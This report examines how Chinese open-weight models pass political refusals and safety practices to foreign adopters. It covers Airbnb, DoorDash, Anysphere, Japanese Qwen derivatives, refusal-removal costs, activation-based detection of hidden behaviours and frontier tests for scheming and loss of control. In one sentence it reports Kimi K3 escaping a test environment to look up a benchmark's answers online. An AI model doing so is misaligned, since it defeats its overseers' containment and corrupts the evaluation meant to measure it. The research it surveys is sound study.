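Airbnb's chief technology officer, Ahmad Al-Dahle, told Mills (2026), in *How I use AI*, that the company's security precautions include attacking its own AI agents to find weaknesses and limiting the data they can reach, so that a misbehaving agent lacks permission to do much harm. He was talking about agents in general, not Qwen specifically. Such tests would not reveal a slanted answer about Xinjiang.

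Airbnb's published research gives some idea of what its engineers try to improve. In *LLM-Friendly Knowledge Representation for Customer Support*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) rewrote the company's support procedures in a format that sets out the customer's intent, the context and the action to take. They then generated artificial examples, trained models on them, and judged the results by accuracy and how long staff spent on each case. These were internal experiments that Airbnb had not applied to its products, so they don't show how it customised Qwen.

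Refusals specific to Chinese models would probably seldom affect this work. Liu and colleagues found that place names in general don't trigger refusals, so a guest asking about check-in times in Taipei should get an ordinary answer. Refusals that Chinese and Western models share could cause more trouble. Support cases include accusations of assault and drug use, and a model that declined to summarise them would leave staff without the facts. Airbnb would have good reason to train away that refusal, even though it might want its public assistant to be cautious about the same subjects.

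### DoorDash: many models, easily replaced

DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had tried, or at least downloaded, models from at least six Chinese companies. It had approved 25 families of Chinese models and deployed them in what it called a "non-trivial" way, with computing and serving costs of at least $5,000 for each, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but DoorDash could replace the models in most other uses almost immediately.

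DoorDash's founder, Andy Fang, had described giving lower-level AI work to Kimi K2.6. Quartz (2026) reports that DoorDash's research lab said Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 both beat the Anthropic models it had used before, and cost less. These reasons concern performance and price. Somebody at DoorDash decides which models to approve, but the number of approved model families doesn't show whether the models' refusals affect that decision.

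The ease of switching is more informative. If DoorDash had built its own rules around what Kimi declines, replacing Kimi would mean rewriting them or teaching them to another model. A company that can change models almost immediately probably doesn't rely on any one model's refusals. The six-month estimate is weak evidence that a company does rely on them, because engineers have to rebuild and retest many other things when they replace part of a large system.

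Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. Alibaba therefore had no contract through which to ask Airbnb for restrictions beyond any in the model's public licence. This could change, since the committees report that some new Chinese licences require large users to negotiate separate agreements.

### Anysphere: heavy retraining for another purpose

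Anysphere had a closer relationship with its supplier. When it launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not at first disclose that the model was built on Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the company confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot then congratulated Anysphere, praised its training, and described an "authorized commercial partnership" through the American hosting company Fireworks AI. The statement sets no conditions on how Composer should behave.

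Lee Robinson, an Anysphere vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing used to build Composer 2 came from the Kimi model. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Anysphere first continued Kimi's pretraining on a large, mostly code dataset, then used reinforcement learning to train it as a programming agent. Composer 2.5 was trained the same way, though *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists its additional training data as undisclosed.

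This much retraining could change Kimi's refusals a lot or very little. Budathoki and colleagues found that training on harmless instructions made several small models comply with more harmful requests, so Anysphere may have weakened Kimi's shared refusals without meaning to. Political refusals might survive better because programming data rarely covers politics, but this is a guess. The clue users noticed was Kimi's name, which doesn't show whether its refusals changed.

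Political tuning may affect the code a model writes. The letter to Airbnb cites research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek's models became significantly more likely to write insecure code when a prompt contained terms that are politically sensitive in China. The chairmen extended the finding to Qwen because Alibaba is subject to the same rules, but Qwen may not have the same flaw. Anysphere could check Composer directly by giving it the same programming tasks with and without a sensitive term and comparing the security of the code.

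### Restrictions that disappear with a change of server

Some restrictions disappear before an adopter does any retraining. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1 with a version that Amazon hosts, using 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. R1's responses differed from those of a group of mostly Western models in all ten categories, while the Amazon version's did not. On 100 questions about divisive American issues, the two versions were nearly indistinguishable.

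DeepSeek's filters or hidden instructions could explain the difference, or Amazon may have changed the model. But moving a model to an American server doesn't reliably remove its restrictions. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 still refused political questions when people ran it privately.

Kimi K3 is an example of the two layers combined. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested whether models assist with influence campaigns and found that K3 complied 64 percentage points less often with prompts critical of China than with benign ones. Moonshot's server blocked 55 of the 200 critical prompts. Even if K3 would have complied with all 55, the blocks would explain at most 27.5 points of the gap, leaving more than 36. A company that runs K3 without Moonshot's filter should therefore expect less restriction, but still some.

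An adopter also has to check for more than refusals. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 through DeepSeek's service to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. Only 12 produced an error or an empty reply. In another 72 cases, R1 discussed the topic in its reasoning but gave a final answer containing none of the topic's keywords. Frank found that reviewers judged 78 percent of R1's answers about Chinese politics to be propaganda, and that 34 percent contained factual errors.

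Qiu and colleagues warned that developers could unknowingly pass such restrictions into their own products. They tested DeepSeek's service but no derivatives of its models, so they could not show how often this happens.

### Four Japanese models built on Qwen

*Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025), a study in Japan, tested derivatives directly. It found 19 open models that six Japanese companies had built from Qwen or DeepSeek by July 2025, with about 133,500 downloads in total. Qwen was popular because it handled Japanese well and its licence allowed commercial use. American adopters give similar practical reasons.

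The researchers tested four Qwen derivatives from three of these companies, along with 17 Chinese models and four versions of Meta's Llama. They asked each model 300 questions in Chinese about subversion, harm to China's national security or image, and separatism. The questions came from a safety-testing set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published. A program then searched each answer for phrases such as "cannot answer", which it counted as refusals, or "as an AI language model", which it counted as reservations.

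| Models | Number tested | Average share refused or answered with reservations | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 17 | 40.7% | 0–67.0% |
| Japanese derivatives of Qwen | 4 | 11.7% | 0–35.7% |
| Llama | 4 | 5.8% | 0–21.3% |

The four derivatives varied widely around their average. Two never used a listed phrase, one did so in 11 percent of its answers, and the last did so in 35.7 percent. The Qwen models in the study ranged from 29.7 to 67 percent, so even the most restricted derivative was near the bottom of that range. Ito and Takaguchi did not name the derivatives, so readers cannot compare each one with its parent.

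The percentages alone are weak evidence of Chinese influence. One Llama model scored 21.3 percent, higher than three of the four derivatives. Western developers might also want a model to refuse many of the questions, such as how to use false information to win support for Uyghur independence. Some of the refusals may therefore reflect norms that Chinese and Western developers share.

The wording of the answers is more convincing. One derivative called Taiwan "an inseparable part of China" and cited the Chinese constitution. Another described the Uyghur independence movement as "illegal, violent and destructive". An American or Japanese developer would have little reason to teach a model these positions, and the answers resemble those from the original Qwen models. They are among the clearest signs that a model's weights carried a local convention across a border.

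The two models with no listed phrases could still have slanted their answers without refusing. Ito and Takaguchi checked by reading individual answers, and confirmed that much of the political content was gone. They could not explain why. All four derivatives had undergone further pretraining on Japanese text, so this pretraining alone doesn't account for the difference. The companies rarely disclosed the rest of their training.

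The results may also overstate what Japanese users encounter. The test instructed every model to answer in Chinese, but these products were made for people who write in Japanese, and models can behave quite differently in another language. Even so, some of the 19 derivatives had entered a government-backed project as "domestic base models", a label that Ito and Takaguchi think calls for caution.

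### Finding sensitivity inside the weights

The split may be due to the Japanese companies starting from different versions of Qwen. Alibaba publishes some models both before and after safety tuning. If the tuning caused most of the political restriction, a company that began with the pretrained version would avoid much of it.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to check a model for hidden behaviors without reading its answers. The method compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing a prompt. The researchers train a reference model to reproduce the tested model's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. They then give both models new prompts and measure where the activations still differ. Large differences suggest that the tested model treats a subject in some special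 way that the ordinary prompts did not reveal.

The team tested 518 groups of ten prompts and gave each group a score:

z = (the group's average difference − the average for ordinary prompts) ÷ the standard deviation for ordinary prompts

The standard deviation measures how much the differences normally vary. For example, if ordinary prompts averaged 0.0020 with a standard deviation of 0.0004, a group averaging 0.0040 would score 5. The team treated scores above about 1.6 as unusually high.

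Politically sensitive questions about China scored 5.01 and 4.33 on two measures of difference for Qwen2.5-7B. They scored only 0.85 and 1.76 for an early DeepSeek model, so the evidence for that model is much weaker. Both models gave far weaker signals than models in which researchers had planted a hidden behaviour.

Haselhorst and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen to match the tuned version on ordinary prompts, but the two models' activations still differed sharply on questions about China. When they did the same with a pair of Llama 2 models, the difference on China was below average. Qwen's sensitivity therefore seems to come from Alibaba's later tuning, although the paper describes the test under the heading of base models, meaning pretrained ones. The test can't show whether Alibaba intended this, or whether the model will refuse, slant its answer or respond normally.

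*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports a related finding in two later models, R1 and Qwen3, which it says share a pattern of internal activity linked to Chinese government positions. The researchers assembled 30 neutrally worded questions, on subjects such as Tibet and media freedom, to measure how that pattern affects the models' answers.

Methods like these could help a company find a restriction without first guessing which subjects to ask about. They require some extra training and access to the weights, which users of open models have. A company that wants a model to summarise phone calls may still decide the search isn't worth the effort.

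### R1 1776: repairing a defect

Perplexity had a stronger reason to check R1 for political restrictions, because people ask its search service about Taiwan and Tiananmen. In February 2025 it released R1 1776, its attempt to train those restrictions out of R1. The name refers to the year of the American Declaration of Independence, so Perplexity was also advertising its disagreement with the Chinese rules.

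A developer who posts online as xlr8harder later found that R1 1776 still refused many requests written in Chinese. The retraining may not have generalised well to that language. R1 may also have had more to unlearn in Chinese, since Waight and colleagues found that text from Chinese state media influences a model most strongly when it answers in Chinese. The company had left in place part of the foreign convention it set out to remove, and customers who wrote only in English would have had little chance of noticing.

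### Which refusals adopters have reason to keep

None of these companies appears to have kept a Chinese political restriction out of agreement with it. Perplexity treated the restrictions as a defect. They were probably irrelevant to most of the work at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which said they chose Chinese models for cost and performance. The Japanese developers came closest to adopting a Chinese convention, since two of their models repeated official Chinese positions, but nothing in Ito and Takaguchi's study suggests that the developers noticed or defended those answers.

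Refusals that China and the West share are more likely to survive, because adopters have their own reasons to want them. Airbnb would not want its assistant to explain bomb-making, whoever trained it. Airbnb can leave Alibaba's tuning alone if it already prevents that, or add a filter if retraining weakens it. The refusal would then survive because Airbnb already held the norm, which would not show that the norm had spread from China.

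Removing such safeguards on purpose is cheap. The House report estimates that $4,400 was enough to cut refusals by Z.ai's newest open model from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent, according to Bot Mutiny. A company serving the public has little reason to pay for that. The greater risk is that it removes them by accident while retraining the model for code or customer support. A developer that checks only how well the model does its job could end up with one that has lost the shared refusals but kept the local ones.

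The committees want buyers to receive an "AI bill of materials" that identifies the models behind a product. With one, Cursor's customers would have known about Kimi from the start. It would be much less useful for predicting the product's behaviour, since four Japanese models with the same Chinese ancestry declined or hedged on anywhere from none to more than a third of the same questions. The committees also recommend systematic evaluation of Chinese models, but those tests would have to cover models derived from them too.

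## Evaluation practices and published safety documents

A testing practice spreads between China and the West only if someone learns about it and adopts it, because users can't tell from a Chinese model's weights which questions its developer tested it with or what scores it had to reach. At first, the tests in China's rules were very different from those Western developers used. Since 2025, some Chinese laboratories have also tested for the dangers that Western developers worry about most. Papers, meetings and official pressure seem to have influenced this change more than the use of foreign models did.

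### What China's rules test

In February 2024 the Chinese standards committee TC260 published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which required companies to assess their services and submit a report when filing the services with the authorities. The requirements already included a list of keywords and banks of test questions, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

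A national standard based on that document, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks. The first eight are violations of "socialist core values". They start with subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism, and also include terrorism, pornography and false information. The others cover discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of individual rights such as privacy, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

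An appendix explains how to assess a model, using three banks of questions.

| Questions | Minimum in the bank | Minimum tested by hand | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to draw out one of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 |
| The model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| The model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A model has to refuse at least 285 of 300 sampled questions that it should refuse, and no more than 15 of 300 that it should answer. The developer updates the question banks every month.

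The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer can't meet the standard by making its model refuse everything about China. But an answer that repeats the official position isn't a refusal and contains none of the forbidden content, so developers have a reason to replace refusals with slanted answers, which is what Frank found in Alibaba's newest small Qwen model. The standard can't be the whole explanation, because an older Qwen model from 2024 also refused almost nothing.

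The standard also gives developers a reason to build restrictions into the weights. It defines model-generated content as what the model writes before further processing, so on a plain reading, a filter that hides bad answers doesn't help a model reach the required 90 percent. A rule for services inside China may therefore influence the weights that people in other countries download.

DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped draft the standard, along with universities, other companies and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The standard's American translators doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

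Similar rules can also arise without borrowing. The standard recommends that a service disclose information about the foundation model it uses. A year after the standard took effect, the House committees asked for an "AI bill of materials" that would give American buyers much the same information. Both governments could see independently that customers often don't know whose model they are using.

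### Testing what a model makes possible

The Chinese standard mainly checks whether a model's answers contain forbidden content, while Western tests for catastrophic misuse measure what an attacker could do with the model's help. None of the standard's 31 risks specifically concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or a model escaping human control, although a question about bombs could fall under terrorism. The 2024 requirements did call for companies to pay close attention to long-term risks.

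*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains how a developer can test for misuse before releasing a model's weights. The developer first trains a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible, for example by removing its refusals and improving its knowledge of biology. The developer then compares the copy with models that attackers can already get, to estimate how much danger the release would add. OpenAI published such a study in 2025, covering biology and cyberattacks.

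Testing a model with ordinary questions reveals only the minimum harm it might do, because an attacker with the weights can alter them. The Chinese standard's question banks have the same limitation. A model could pass the refusal test even if its refusals were as easy to remove as Kimi K2.5's.

Some Western testing is also a response to law. According to Tse and colleagues, the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models, including open ones, to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents.

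### The Shanghai assessment

A government-backed institute in China was already testing for catastrophic risks before the national standard took effect. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, assessed recent leading models in seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that escapes human control
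- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion

The laboratory considered where people would use a model, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make that harm possible. It then placed each model in a green, yellow or red zone for each risk. The green zone calls for only standard precautions, the yellow zone for stronger safeguards, and the red zone for limits on development or release.

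No model was in the red zone, and none reached the yellow zone for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone.

A February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covers five areas and leaves out biological and chemical risks and collusion. It adds harder cyberattack scenarios and tests whether models can persuade other models. It also examines agents that go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools, and tests countermeasures.

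These categories have little in common with the 31 risks in the Chinese standard. They are much closer to the concerns of Western laboratories and share some of their vocabulary. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present another Chinese test of frontier risks, *ForesightSafety Bench*. Several of them work at the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. "Superalignment" was the name OpenAI gave in 2023 to its research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. The shared name suggests that one group has read the other's work, though it doesn't show that they test models in the same way.

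The Shanghai researchers probably did not get these risk categories from using foreign models. They might have asked Claude or GPT which risks to test for, but American developers had already published their lists.

### What developers publish with their models

Chinese developers routinely publish test results of their models' capabilities. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on its Kimi blog in October 2026 with a chart of 14 tests of coding, science and office work, and compared the model with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot ran most of its Kimi tests inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Chinese and American companies therefore test capability in many of the same ways, since customers compare their models directly.

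Safety results are much less regular.

| Model | Developer | Safety work made public |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | A 12-page safety report |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | No safety section listed by Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | A section on safety evaluations |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | None at release |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | A test of hacking ability with and without security data |
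| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | None, according to the research organisation SaferAI |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Outside security partners tested it before the weights came out |

Moonshot published safety results for Kimi K2, none for K2.5, and then unusually frank test results for K3.1 Pro. The unexplained gap suggests that the company does not regard disclosure as an obligation.

DeepSeek also submitted its R1 research to *Nature*, which published it in September 2025, eight months after the model's release. Tse and colleagues list this kind of peer review as good practice. Reviewers can ask for safety information that customers never request, so journals could spread disclosure practices even between companies that don't use each other's models.

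Z.ai's release practices changed most sharply. It released GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026 without publishing safety results. In August it gave vetted security partners early access to GLM-5.3, then opened the model to more users, and published the weights only after completing safety evaluations. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay in publishing the weights to cybersecurity risk.

Something must have changed at Z.ai within two months. In July, British and American government testers had published results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, including a comparison in the Kimi K3 assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, and Z.ai may have delayed in response. The delay may also have been a response to GLM-5.3 itself, which was better at hacking than its predecessor. Either explanation is more plausible than the idea that Z.ai learned staged release from Claude's answers.

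### The hacking data removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The strongest candidate for an adopted safety practice is Moonshot's decision to remove cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Maier, who gives the fullest account, Moonshot noticed as it trained the model further that it was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Moonshot traced the improvement to security tasks in its reinforcement learning and security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final tuning.

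Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. To measure the effect, it compared the resulting model with one trained with that data. Both had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run code the model chose.

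*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports scores for two other open models on the same test.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, and moved it from above DeepSeek's model to below it. But it still solves 81 percent of the tasks, which makes it a powerful hacking tool and far better at them than K3, which Moonshot had released only three months earlier.

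The results also suggest that the shortage of attacks in Claude's answers was not the main reason K3 was poor at building exploits. K3.1 Pro, which started from K3, scored almost 48 points higher even though Moonshot had removed the security data from the additional training. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from general programming practice.

### Moonshot's reasons

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It also said open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. Maier adds that Moonshot considered the release acceptable because closed models that had been public for at least three months were still better at hacking.

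This reasoning resembles an argument about "marginal risk" that Western researchers had made by early 2024. They argued that releasing a tool adds little danger if attackers can already get one at least as good. Tse and colleagues cite this argument and recommend comparing a new open model with existing ones before release.

Tse and colleagues also give a good reason to think Moonshot's rule is too lenient. Nobody can watch for abuse or close accounts once people have downloaded the weights. An open model can therefore be more dangerous than a closed one that is better at hacking, so they want stricter limits for open models. They warn that small increases in risk can add up over several releases. Moonshot's rule would allow this, since open models could keep getting better at hacking as long as closed ones stayed ahead.

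Moonshot and Western researchers both argue by comparing a new model with what is already available. They may still apply different standards, because they can disagree about how much weight to give a closed model's filters.

### Where the idea may have come from

Through training on Claude's answers, Moonshot could hardly have learned to remove this data, because those answers don't show which documents Anthropic leaves out of its training data or why.

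Published research is a more likely way for safety norms to spread. Tse and colleagues cite three studies from 2025, one of them on Anthropic's alignment blog, to support filtering dangerous material out of training data. In such research, models that never learned the material were much harder to retrain for harmful purposes than models that developers had tried to make safe afterwards, and the filtering didn't hurt performance on unrelated tasks.

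Moonshot instead removed the material from later stages of training, starting from K3, which had already been pretrained. K3.1 Pro may therefore retain knowledge that a model trained on filtered data from the beginning would lack. The accounts by AsiaOne, Constantin and Maier don't mention any paper or foreign company that Moonshot was following.

Moonshot also had Chinese precedents. The Standardization Administration of China requires providers to filter all their training data for illegal and unhealthy information, and forbids them to use any source with more than 5 percent such content. A company that already does this could add hacking to what it filters out without any Western example. Z.ai had also been cautious with GLM-5.3 two months earlier.

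Several governments were putting pressure on Moonshot at the time. In July, British and American testers found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Constantin reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, and that the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

AsiaOne reports that the Chinese government also proposed tighter rules a week before Moonshot's announcement. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict exports of AI tools that find software flaws. Moonshot could not have retrained and retested such a large model in a week, so the draft came too late to have caused the cuts, but the company may have known that the rules were coming.

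Research and China's existing rules probably made data filtering an obvious method, and pressure from governments probably gave Moonshot a reason to use it on hacking data. Cross-border model use contributed indirectly. K3 attracted official attention partly because anyone in the world could download it, and Moonshot was careful with K3.1 Pro because it planned to release those weights too. Foreign use would therefore be a motive for the filtering, even though the practice didn't come from a foreign model.

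### Z.ai's framework and its footnotes

The framework by Tse and colleagues is better evidence of a norm spreading, because they name their sources. Five of the contributors work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that promotes AI safety, and three work for Z.ai. They adapted a broader framework that Concordia had written with Shanghai AI Laboratory and kept its green, yellow and red zones.

Its section on reducing risk cites guidance from the UK AI Security Institute eight times. It also cites Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, on the gradual release of open models. Stephen Casper, who gave feedback on the draft, had written or co-written at least six of the works it cites. Concordia had also discussed open-weight risks at two workshops in 2026, one at a conference in Paris and one in Shanghai co-hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI.

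Concordia resembles the "norm entrepreneurs" whom Finnemore and Sikkink describe. It collects ideas from home and abroad, organizes discussions of them, and persuades a developer to publicly endorse the result. This requires deliberate work by people who can explain why they want the norm.

The framework draws on TC260 as well as Western sources. TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and specify prohibited uses. The framework leaves out one foreign concern, the risk that people lose control of AI, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that releasing weights increases this risk.

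A written framework is still weaker evidence than a change in practice. Z.ai helped write this one after releasing GLM-5.3, and the text uses that release as an example of what developers should do. Stronger evidence would be Z.ai delaying or cancelling a later model because it did badly on one of the framework's tests. Otherwise the framework could turn out to be decoupling, a change on paper only.

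### Chinese models in Western safety research

Western researchers now rely heavily on Chinese models to develop safety methods. Anthropic, for example, used Qwen models in a 2026 study of automated alignment research, in which AI systems do some of the work of making AI safe. Much of the research on distillation and hidden behaviours has also used Qwen. Tse and colleagues write that open models appeal to researchers because they can examine the parameters directly and repeat each other's experiments.

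In this case, use of the models does shape research practice, because it determines which model a method works on first, and this can affect the conclusions. In the experiments by König and colleagues, for example, weakened refusals passed from teacher to student much more readily in Qwen than in Llama. A researcher who tested only Qwen might have overestimated how general the danger is.

But the researchers use Qwen because it is cheap, well studied and easy to obtain, much as biologists use a standard strain of mouse. They are not adopting Alibaba's views about safety. Influence could also run back to China, because Alibaba could easily adopt a method that Western researchers have already shown to work on Qwen. None of these studies reports that Alibaba has done so.

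### New tests prompted by foreign use

The spread of Chinese models has also given foreigners new reasons to test them. According to Tse and colleagues, the European code of practice treats a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A European company that retrains Qwen heavily enough could therefore become responsible for evaluating it, even if Alibaba has already tested it.

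The US agency NIST now examines models for political content, as Chinese assessors do, but it treats agreement with Beijing as a fault. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST compared Kimi with GPT-5 and other models on a "CCP alignment score", which measures how closely a model's answers follow the positions of the Chinese Communist Party.

Ito and Takaguchi did something similar in Japan, with questions covering the first three risks in China's national standard. Refusing such questions could help a model pass under that standard, but Ito and Takaguchi counted refusals as possible signs of Chinese influence.

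The use of Chinese models is a likely cause of the new tests in Japan and the United States. Japanese companies were already building on Qwen, and the American government began its evaluations as Chinese models gained users abroad. The testers learned about a Chinese norm in some detail and built tests to detect it so that others could avoid it.
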